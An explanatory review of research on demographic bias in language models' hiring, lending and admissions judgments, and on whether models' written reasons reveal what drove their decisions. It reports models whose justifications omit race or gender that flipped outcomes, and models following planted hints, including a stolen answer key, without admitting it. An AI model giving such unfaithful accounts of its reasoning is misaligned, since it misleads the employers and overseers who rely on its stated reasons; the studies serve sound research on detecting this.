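A language model can rate hundreds of thousands of invented applications, while a recruiter might tire after a few dozen. This lets researchers use a *full factorial design*, which includes a candidate for every possible combination of traits. Among real applicants, those with more experience also tend to charge more and have better references, so it is hard to tell which of these raised a score. In a full factorial design, each level of experience appears equally often with each price, each reputation and each name. If experienced candidates still score higher on average, the cause must be their experience.

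Researchers then fit an equation to the scores:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + cg + d₁x₁g + d₂x₂g + …

Each *x* is 1 if the candidate has a particular credential and 0 otherwise. The letter *g* marks the candidate's group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. Each *b* is the number of points a credential adds to a man's score, and the matching *d* is how many more points (or fewer, if negative) it adds to a woman's. The *c* term is the gap in score between a woman and a man who have none of the credentials. If every *d* is zero, *c* is the same bonus or penalty for every woman.

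Suppose everyone starts with 5 points. A degree adds 1 point for a man and 2 for a woman, while experience adds 2 for a man and 1 for a woman. Then *c* is 0, *d* is +1 for the degree and −1 for experience, and the scores are:

| Credentials | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Degree only | 6 | 7 |
| Experience only | 7 | 6 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Men and women both average 6.5, so an audit that compared only average scores would find no bias. But if 80% of real applicants had only experience and 20% had only a degree, men would average 6.8 and women 6.2.

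### How Gemini scored 10,800 freelancers

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used this method on invented profiles of freelance web developers in France. The researchers all work for Malt, a European freelance marketplace, and used its data to make the profiles realistic. The 10,800 profiles varied in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, education and several other traits. Each had the first name of a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. The researchers left out Arabic women because very few work as developers on the platform.

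The researchers matched every profile with 16 project briefs, which made 172,800 pairs. For each pair, Gemini gave a hiring probability on a 10-point scale (2.5 meant 25%) and justified it in up to two sentences. The scores averaged 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

An equation without any *d* terms explained 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much as if it were adding up points. A candidate with less experience than the brief required lost 2.25 points. A female name changed the score by 0.002 points on average and an Arabic name by 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant.

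When Hoffmann and colleagues added the *d* terms, differences appeared. They had coded the ideal candidate as zero, so each *x* marks a shortcoming. These are some of their results for men with Arabic names:

| Shortcoming | Average effect on score | Difference for Arabic-named men |
|---|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 | +0.071 |
| No history on the platform | −1.19 | −0.068 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.69 | +0.019 |
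| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.50 | +0.029 |

The model penalized Arabic-named men slightly less for lacking experience. The difference was 0.071 points, or 0.7 percentage points on the hiring scale, which is about 3% of the penalty.

These numbers are small, but a flat preference for one group can't explain them, because it would favor the same man each time. With an otherwise ideal profile, an Arabic-named man scored 0.026 points below a European man. If both lacked experience, the equation puts the Arabic-named man 0.045 points ahead (−0.026 + 0.071). If both instead had enough experience but no history on the platform, it puts him 0.094 points behind.

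For European women, the model was stricter about experience in the client's industry and about charging too little, but more lenient about charging too much, lacking experience or having only a bachelor's degree. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered an otherwise ideal European man's score by almost 0.10 points. The penalty for a woman was 0.014 points smaller, a reduction of about a seventh, but both penalties were tiny.

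#### How much do these differences matter?

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong, since the differences they list are mostly a few hundredths of a point on a 10-point scale. They also write that minority candidates with weaker profiles, such as a partial skill match, face harsher penalties. But in their estimates, the model was more lenient toward Arabic-named men whose skills didn't match.

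A shift of 0.07 points can change the order of two candidates only if their scores are already that close. This could happen regularly on a platform that ranks thousands of similar freelancers, but the shift would rarely change a decision to accept or reject someone. Yes-or-no decisions can also hide differences that appear in scores. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of several models, some required credentials affected scores more than others in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. When the models had to give a yes-or-no decision, some credentials mattered more than others in only 15. The audit also found no overall difference in scores between 80 Indian names, but it analyzed names and credentials separately, so it doesn't show whether credentials counted differently for different names.

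Direct comparison may produce more bias than scoring one candidate at a time. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank three profiles, names and education counted for more, and experience and reputation counted for less. They also repeated the scoring experiment with writers of search-engine content, a field in which most of the platform's freelancers are women. The model penalized women on average and slightly favored men with Arabic names, so the near-zero average effects for developers don't hold for every job.

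The study is also limited because Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one older model, in French, with a single scoring prompt. They based their standard errors on only 16 briefs, and using so few can make estimates look more precise than they are. Malt had an interest in the results because it used the same model on its platform, although a finding that the model treats groups differently isn't obviously convenient for the company.

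### Preferences that don't reveal the weights

Most other studies of hiring by language models measure whom the models favor. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of résumés that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, accepted white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Most later models also favored women. These gaps could come from a fixed bonus for one group, from weighing the same qualification differently for different groups, or from both.

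In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman whose documents differed. In 12 of the scenarios, the chosen person benefited, for example by getting a job promotion, a university place or a loan. Rozado gave each model every pair of documents twice, swapping the names and gender labels the second time. A model that judged only the documents would pick the same document both times, and so choose the man once and the woman once.

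The models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. They judged each pair of documents twice, and the woman won both times in about 13 more pairs per 100 than the man did. Removing the explicit gender label but keeping the names reduced the women's share to 54.1%. The preference disappeared when being chosen was bad for the person, as in a layoff or an eviction.

These choices resemble those in the construction job study, where people tended to prefer the man whichever credentials he had. But Rozado didn't measure which strengths each document contained or how much weight the models gave them. The models may have added the same small bonus for every woman, which would change the outcome only when the candidates were close, or they may have given more weight to whatever strengths the woman's document contained. The models also chose the first candidate listed 57.2% of the time, an effect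 about as large as that of gender. Ten of the 20 models had written the documents, so the candidates may have been more evenly matched than real ones.

A full factorial design can show whether models weigh a qualification differently for different groups, but only if researchers report the interactions between qualification and group. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for an operations manager job from 0 to 100, with every combination of race, gender and degree appearing equally often. On average, being Black added 1.14 points, being a woman 0.37 and having a degree 2.13. Chupilkin reports only these separate effects and the group averages, not whether a degree added more for one group than another.

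Even the *d* terms could be misleading here, because 14% of the hiring ratings were 100, the maximum. Suppose a model adds 3 points for a degree and 2 for being Black. A white applicant who starts at 96 rises to 99 with a degree. A Black applicant who starts at 98 would rise to 101, but the scale stops at 100. The degree would seem to be worth 3 points to the white applicant and 2 to the Black applicant, although the model weighed it equally for both.

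#### When one candidate is clearly better

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a second test of whether models weigh the same qualification differently for different people. They gave nine models pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant credentials and one to three more. If the models gave Black candidates less credit for the extra credentials, they should have passed over the stronger candidate more often when that candidate was Black. But candidates of different races and genders benefited from such errors at similar rates.

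This is evidence against large differences in weights, though shifts as small as Gemini's would probably have gone undetected. It is also weak evidence about constructed criteria, which can only arise when candidates have different strengths. When the candidates were equally qualified and the résumés signaled race and gender explicitly, the models wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

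### Changing the job instead of the candidate

A model may also respond differently to the same job description depending on the candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested this in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* with six small models that anyone can download. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Some of the job advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive," while others used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive."

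Women received an average of 6.72 for the competitive jobs and 7.53 for the collaborative ones, while men received 6.85 and 7.11. The gap between the two job types was about three times as large for women, but the researchers tested it separately for each gender and didn't test whether the women's gap differed from the men's.

The differences by race were larger. When advertisements emphasized tradition and "seamless cultural fit" instead of equal opportunity, recommendation scores fell by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for white candidates. However, white candidates had the lowest scores under the equal-opportunity wording, 7.16, compared with 8.45 for Black candidates.

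In this experiment, the *x* in the equation is a feature of the job rather than a credential. The models couldn't have weighed anyone's credentials differently, because the prompt said only that the candidate was looking for a new job. They may have applied the same criteria to everyone but assumed that women were less competitive, which would be stereotyping. With so little other information, the models also had more reason to rely on gender or race than they would with a full résumé.

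### Why unequal weights aren't yet constructed criteria

A model that always gives experience less weight for women applies a fixed rule to the whole group. Constructed criteria would instead change with the strengths of whichever candidate the model preferred.

In fact, constructed criteria may not show up in the *d* terms at all. Suppose a model scores women by giving education and experience equal weight. For men, it gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever score is higher and 0.4 to the other:

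| Education | Experience | Woman's total | Man's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Raising a woman's education from 4 to 8 adds 2 points. For a man, it adds 2.4 points if his experience is 4 and 1.6 if it is 8, an average of 2. The same is true of experience. Both *d* terms are therefore zero, and the only gender difference in the equation is a flat bonus of 0.2 points for men. A researcher would conclude that the model weighs credentials equally for everyone, when it gives more weight to each man's stronger credential.

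An extra term for the combination of education, experience and gender would reveal the pattern, since men gain only when their two scores conflict. But the model might be giving men with mixed records the benefit of the doubt, as white students may have done for the white peer counselor, so scores alone can't show what the model treats as a requirement of the job.

### A stricter test

Researchers could test a model for constructed criteria by adapting the police chief experiment. They would give the model the four versions of the application in separate sessions and ask for the same ratings in the same order: the strength of each credential, its importance for the job, and whether to hire the candidate. The evidence would again be importance ratings that rise and fall with the preferred candidate's credentials but not with the other candidate's.

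Existing studies include parts of this design. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit in Japanese, had models score candidates on their relevance to the role, professional experience, cultural fit and overall quality, and explain each score, but not rate how important each quality was. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which is about grading text rather than hiring, describes two ways to get weights from a model. The model can assign a number to each criterion, or it can choose the more important criterion in every possible pair, and an algorithm then turns those choices into weights. With only two criteria, pairwise comparison would detect a change in which one matters more but miss a smaller shift, so numerical weights would suit this test better. The order of the options also affects models' answers, so researchers would need to present the criteria in both orders.

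As with people, researchers should first give each model candidates with identical credentials to see whom it prefers. Many recent models favor women, so the theory predicts that those models shift their criteria in women's favor.

Sample size would be less of a problem than it was in 2005, but repeating the same question a thousand times would add little, because Gemini's scores varied between runs for only 2.5% of the pairs that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Researchers would need to vary the jobs, names, credentials and models instead. They should also leave out the police chief job, because the original experiment may be in a model's training data and the model may recognize the test, as experienced human participants can.

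Researchers could then compare the importance ratings with the weights they estimate from the model's scores. A model might rate education as equally important for everyone but still give women more points for the same education. The bias would then appear in its scores but not in its stated criteria.

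## What reasons do models give when a demographic detail changes the decision?

Models usually give ordinary professional reasons, such as the applicant's experience or debts, and rarely mention the demographic detail. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found no mention of race or gender in any of the justifications they checked, even when changing only the name and pronouns on a résumé had changed the decision. In some published examples, the model treats the same fact as a serious problem in one version and a minor one in the other. This looks a lot like casuistry, although chance could explain some of the examples.

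### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks used real résumés from people in information technology. They changed the name, pronouns and email address so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With little else in the prompt, the models showed almost no gap between groups, as earlier researchers had found.

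The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose to between 6 and 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 2 points to 11. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps reached 12 points. The models consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

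In those tests, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered only yes or no. When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Even on anonymized résumés, the models preferred members of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to members of one at Georgetown or Emory. This preference shrank when the researchers edited how the models represented race internally, so race probably accounts for much of it, though a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

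### One résumé, two assessments

To check for any sign of this in the models' justifications, Karvonen and Marks searched them for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any in the answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning and had just told the model not to discriminate.

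Claude Sonnet 4 is a better test because its developers trained it to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped and again found no reasoning that acknowledged race or gender.

They published one flipped pair in full. The résumé belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, a degree in electrical engineering and a military background. The prompt said that more than 200 people had applied to Meta and only 20 could have an interview. Claude accepted the résumé when it came from "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and rejected it when it came from "Todd Baker (He/him)":

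| On the résumé | Claude's assessment of Williams | Claude's assessment of Baker |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years in IT | Well beyond what a mid-level job needs | A strength, but perhaps not enough for the top tier |
| Government and military career | Core skills would transfer to a private company | A reason to doubt that he is in the top tier |
| Format | Could be more polished, but not a reason to reject her | Outdated, and a reason to reject him |
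| Little sign of modern technology | May not match Meta's needs | A reason to reject him |
| No location given | Not mentioned | A possible problem |

Claude listed nearly the same strengths and weaknesses for Williams and Baker, so it didn't misread the credentials, but it weighed the weaknesses differently. Of the possible causes of a biased choice, this looks most like a shift in criteria. But because the two candidates have the same credentials, we can't tell from this pair whether Claude constructed criteria, gave Williams a fixed bonus, or held Baker to a higher standard.

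### Searching for biases nobody thought of

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasons. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
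2. For each factor, another model writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the factor and one with less. A third model looks for accidental differences between the versions. This check removed 42% of the candidate factors.
3. The model under test decides on both versions in each pair and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test, McNemar's test, shows whether the flipped decisions lean in one direction.
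5. Another model reads the reasoning in the flipped cases. If more than 30% of it cites the factor as a reason, the researchers drop the factor, because the model has disclosed it.

To save money, they also skip testing any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications. Saying that religion isn't relevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating that an applicant is Hindu doesn't. Any factor that remains after every step is an unverbalized bias.

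Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure by giving one model artificial biases. In 40 cases they told it to favor certain applicants and hide this in its reasoning, and in another 40 they told it to favor them openly. The procedure detected 34 of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

#### How McNemar's test works

McNemar's test excludes pairs in which the model made the same decision both times, because they don't show which version was favored. If the factor has no effect, the decisions that changed should go in each direction about equally often.

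Suppose researchers test 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The model approves only the woman in 180 pairs and only the man in 90. The gap in approval rates is (180 − 90) / 2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(180 − 90)² / (180 + 90) = 8,100 / 270 = 30

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual .05 level. If gender made no difference, chance would produce a value of 30 or more about once in 23 million tests.

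Testing many factors makes false positives more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the significance threshold of .05 by the number of factors. With 100 factors, the statistic must exceed about 12. For the same gap, the statistic is smaller when more decisions flip. If 400 decisions had flipped in the woman's favor and 310 in the man's, the gap would still be 3.6 points, but the statistic would be only 11.4 and the result would no longer be significant.

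Gao and colleagues used a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Of their 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443, which gives a statistic of about 186. For the much newer GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 871 and 904, which gives a statistic of 0.6. Changing the name changed that model's decision in more than 7% of the pairs, but the changes did not significantly favor either race.

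### Results for hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows whom each model favored without usually saying so, and by how many percentage points. They often tested one factor in several ways, for example by changing pronouns or first names, and the table gives the largest result:

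| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 5.1, Black applicants 3.7 | Ethnic minorities 6.0, religious minorities 3.7 | Minorities 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.8, good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Black applicants 3.3 | Women 2.1, good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | Minorities 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Minorities 5.1 |
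| GPT-4.1 | Women 3.0, Black applicants 3.4 | Women 1.7 | Women 2.7, minorities 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black applicants 3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Women 3.7, Black applicants 5.1, Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2, minorities 2.2 | Women 6.0 |

A factor missing from the table may still have influenced the model. Grok often speculated about applicants' backgrounds in its answers, writing in one admissions case that an applicant's probable minority status "adds diversity value." It cited race in 67.5% of its answers to the original university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore dropped race for Grok before testing its effect. They write that the underlying biases still exist, but they didn't measure whether Grok was as biased on race as GPT-4.1 or only mentioned race more often.

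#### The same debt, two conclusions

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to paying debts) as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer cited religion as a reason. Overall, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

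Claude assessed the ratio the same way in both cases but gave it different weight. In another pair, it changed its assessment of the credential itself, the applicant's income. A janitor who reported an income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income was implausibly high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan.

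Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed a university applicant who had perfect grades and a mediocre score of 1130 on the SAT admissions test, and who had founded a computer science club. As in Hodson's admissions experiment, where students could emphasize either grades or test scores, the model could emphasize either one. When the applicant was named Christopher Taylor, Gemini called the test score a "significant hurdle" and rejected him. When the applicant was named Christina Taylor, it wrote that the score might not reflect her full potential, praised her achievements outside class, and admitted her.

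#### Did gender decide Christina's case?

Gender may not have caused the different decisions in the Taylor pair. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer for each version, using a setting that lets a model's answers vary between runs. Gemini might have reached two different decisions on the same application if given it twice.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how often the demographic detail decided the outcome. In 1,290 pairs, Gemini admitted women 4.3 percentage points more often (p ≈ .0001), which implies roughly 128 flips in favor of women and 72 in favor of men. If the 72 were due to chance, about as many of the 128 could be too, which leaves only about 56 that gender must have decided. The janitor's case is more convincing because the same calculation for ethnicity gives about 118 flips toward the minority applicant and 29 the other way, so ethnicity probably decided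 most of the 118.

Researchers could measure this noise by also giving the model two identical copies of each application. Among pairs that received different decisions, they could then compare how much the model's reasons differed when the applications were identical and when a demographic detail had been changed. If the reasons differed just as much between identical copies, the contrast between Christopher's assessment and Christina's would mostly reflect the model's inconsistency.

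#### Most influences do appear in the reasons

Models' stated reasons sometimes include the details that affect their decisions. When Arcuschin and colleagues moved a job applicant's address from abroad to the employer's city, the acceptance rate rose by 20 points, and location appeared in the reasoning in every case they checked where the decision changed. Adding signs that the applicant was eager to learn raised the rate by 18 points, and that eagerness also appeared in the reasoning.

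In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the loan task to QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two models built from the same base. QwQ had extra training in reasoning, while Qwen's training was more conventional. The researchers dropped 96 of the 99 factors that significantly changed QwQ's decisions, because the model cited them often enough. For Qwen, they dropped 104 of 107, also leaving 3. The extra training therefore didn't make the model noticeably more likely to cite what influenced its decisions.

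Of the six factors that the two models rarely cited, five concerned gender, race or ethnicity, and the sixth was a formal tone. This fits casuistry, but six is a small number. The prompt used to generate candidate factors also included a request for protected attributes, such as race, so these may have been overrepresented among the candidates.

### Why do the models mostly favor women and minorities?

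Arcuschin and colleagues report that all 22 of the unverbalized gender biases they found favored women, and all 21 of the race and ethnicity biases favored minorities. Many of these results come from testing the same model on the same task with slightly different wording, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. Still, Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction in every model they tested, and most of the newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues either showed bias in that direction or showed no gap.

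Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the bias, since they could act as a hint about whom to hire. They deleted those statements and found a similar bias. The bias also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Gao and colleagues think the cause is post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. In their audit, the only model that favored white candidates also favored men, and the models that favored Black candidates tended to favor women. We would expect this pattern if one kind of training had shifted both preferences. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model before and after post-training.

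The direction of the bias varies between studies. In an experiment set in Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models favored résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias. Gemini also penalized women on average when Hoffmann and colleagues asked it to score writers of search-engine content. Arcuschin and colleagues used only one job description, for a software engineer, so their hiring results may not apply to nurses or chief executives.

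#### More job offers, but less pay

A model can also favor women on one question and men on another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models 120 real résumés with names or pronouns that indicated the candidate's gender. They asked the models in separate sessions how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and generally rated women as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less money.

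The pay gap was usually small. At worst, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but across all industries the gap was less than 3 cents. The experiment comes from a 2024 thesis and used models that are now old, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whom a model favors by asking different questions.

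One possible explanation is that a model treats "Would you hire this person?" as a question about what is right, but treats a question about salary as a request to estimate what people usually earn. Gerszberg and colleagues didn't test this, but a later experiment with newer models makes it more plausible.

#### What newer models choose and what they predict

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and openly stated demographic traits. They asked who was likely to get the position, then asked in a separate prompt who should get it. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than any model in the studies of written reasons.

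In one pair, the candidates for a technician's job differed only in race. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the employer would pick the white candidate, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get the job. GPT-5.5 treated the two candidates equally on both questions. Since Claude discussed race when predicting the employer's decision, it is unlikely that models simply avoid the subject.

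In hiring decisions, all six models leaned toward the candidate from the marginalized group, but the order of the candidates had a much larger effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose someone, it picked the first candidate listed about 90% of the time. On average across both orders, it chose the marginalized candidate about 56% of the time. Bhargava and colleagues always listed the more privileged candidate first in their main test, so Claude seemed to favor privileged candidates until the researchers reversed the order.

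Most of these candidates differed in several traits at once, so the preference can't be attributed to race or gender alone. The researchers also classified only the models' decisions and did not assess whether the reasons the models gave were accurate. The preference for women and minorities seems to have persisted into 2026, at least in some models, but there is less evidence about whether newer models are more open about it.

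### Are the effects too small to matter?

The unverbalized biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found averaged 3.4 percentage points and never exceeded 6. The researchers reported only significant results and sometimes stopped a test early because the evidence looked strong, and both practices tend to exaggerate the size of biases. They say the figures should be read as lower bounds because their strict tests would miss weaker biases, but missing those doesn't make the reported ones underestimates.

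They also repeated some hiring tests on Gemma 3 12B without stopping early. Changing the applicant's race now gave Black applicants an advantage of 2.0 to 2.3 points, and changing gender gave women an advantage of 0.2 to 2.0 points. Emphasizing basic Microsoft Office skills raised the acceptance rate by 1.2 to 2.2 points, which is close to the effect of race.

But a similar gap among human employers is widely considered serious. Employers in the 2022 study of large US companies were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Those employers contacted relatively few people, though, so the gap reduced Black applicants' chances by a larger proportion. A gap of 3.4 points gives one group about 40% more interviews than the other if the average interview rate is 10%, but only about 9% more if it is 40%.

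Not all the gaps are small even by this measure. Mistral Small 24B accepted about 40% of candidates for interviews when the prompt included details about the company, so its 11-point gap implies that it accepted roughly 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white ones. An employer who used it to screen 10,000 equally qualified applicants, half Black and half white, would interview about 550 more Black candidates than white ones. The model's written reasons would do little to help the employer notice this.

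### Leaving out a factor or inventing a reason?

As in the jury selection experiment, a stated reason can be true but incomplete. Claude may really have counted Todd Baker's military background against him, since it listed the same concern about Tamika Williams. If the decision was close, the name might have changed it, while the stated reasons accurately described everything else that mattered.

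The instructions could also explain some omissions, since a model told not to consider race is less likely to write about it, even if race affects its decision. But this can't explain every case. Arcuschin and colleagues used an admissions prompt that didn't mention discrimination and instructed models to consider all relevant factors, and most models still rarely cited gender or race.

Omission alone also doesn't explain why Claude assessed the same facts differently. If it had judged the janitor's application identically in both versions and silently added a bonus for one ethnicity, it would have doubted his income both times. Instead, its reasoning left out ethnicity and also raised possible fraud as a ground for rejecting the white applicant, but not the Black applicant with the same income.

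But flipped pairs are a biased sample. As in the construction job study, the reasons would normally change with the decision, whatever caused the decision to change. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying pairs where the decision stayed the same. If Claude also criticized military experience more harshly for white men it accepted, the name would be changing how the model assessed the credential, not only which decision it justified.

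## Do a model's stated reasons produce its decision or cover for something else?

A model's stated reasons can do both. A planted hint or an applicant's name can change which reasons a model writes, and those reasons can then change its decision. Other stated reasons seem to make no difference to the decision. The evidence on hiring is thin because it comes mainly from one experiment with one small model.

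### Planting a hint

When changing a name flips some hiring decisions, researchers can estimate how many the name decided, but usually not which ones. They have more control with a *planted hint*, a cue to a particular answer that they add to a question to see whether the model follows it and says so. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
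2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model's answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases admits relying on the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions on subjects from law to graduate-level science. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint:

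| Hint | What the prompt said | Answers that changed to the hinted one | Reasoning that admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous answer | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grading | The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
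| Unauthorized access | This answer comes from a break-in to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly higher for larger models.

The models admitted using the stolen answer key more often than any other hint, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they concealed whatever looked bad. They may have treated this hint as an instruction, because it also told them to use the information. They were least open about the two hints that resemble ordinary social pressure, which were deferring to an expert and staying consistent with oneself.

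#### What counts as admitting it?

The rates depend heavily on how researchers write the hints and judge the reasoning. In an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning disclosed its use of hints only 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of disclosure, and that the model may have changed.

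Young also scored the reasoning by searching for telltale phrases, with a panel of three models deciding the unclear cases. By that method, 97.3% of the reasoning that followed an expert's opinion mentioned the hint, compared with 53.9% when Claude judged it. A model can mention a hint without citing it as a reason. For example, it might write that a professor favors B, say it will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at B.

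Some answers may also have changed by accident. Young's sixth hint only reordered the options so that the target came first, and 186 of 5,976 answers changed to the target. If accidental changes were equally common with the previous-answer hint, they would account for 186 of its 650 cases. Those cases would involve no influence for a model to admit, so the true admission rate for that hint could be about 50% rather than 35.5%.

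The final answer is much less informative than the reasoning before it. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but they may have left it out because final answers are often short and the prompt asked only for a choice. Either way, an employer who reads only a model's final justification could miss an influence that the model discussed in its reasoning.

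### Which comes first, the answer or the argument?

Reasoning that leads to a hinted answer can be hard to recognize, because each step may be true and sensible. Suppose a model must decide whether cause A or cause B better explains a rise in prices, and would normally consider both and choose A. With a hint toward B, it might start with the evidence for B, correctly find that it fits, and answer B without considering A.

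In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of rationalization inside three small models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In one example, a model answered A to a question, then changed to B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct. They gave the model's entire written reasoning to another model, GPT-5-nano, which failed to detect the tag's influence.

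Mirtaheri and Belkin detected it with *probes*, small programs trained to predict something about a model from its internal activity. They trained the probes on cases where the reasoning didn't explicitly mention the hint. Some probes read the model's activity after it had processed the question but before it wrote any reasoning, and predicted whether its answer would change to the hinted one.

These early probes had AUCs between 65% and 82%. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a case in which the hint will change the model's answer than to one in which it won't, so guessing would achieve 50%. The early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read all the reasoning, at telling whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given it without the hint. Probes that read the model's activity at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

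This suggests that something about the eventual answer is often settled before the argument begins, but not necessarily the answer itself. A model that knows little about a subject is easier to sway, so a probe could predict the change by detecting uncertainty, even if the model hasn't yet settled on its final answer. An AUC of 65% to 82% also leaves many cases that the probe can't predict.

One of the three types of hint also made rationalization likely by design. Mirtaheri and Belkin inserted the hinted answer into the conversation as though the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. A person asked to explain an answer would also tend to defend it. This type of hint changed more answers than the other two.

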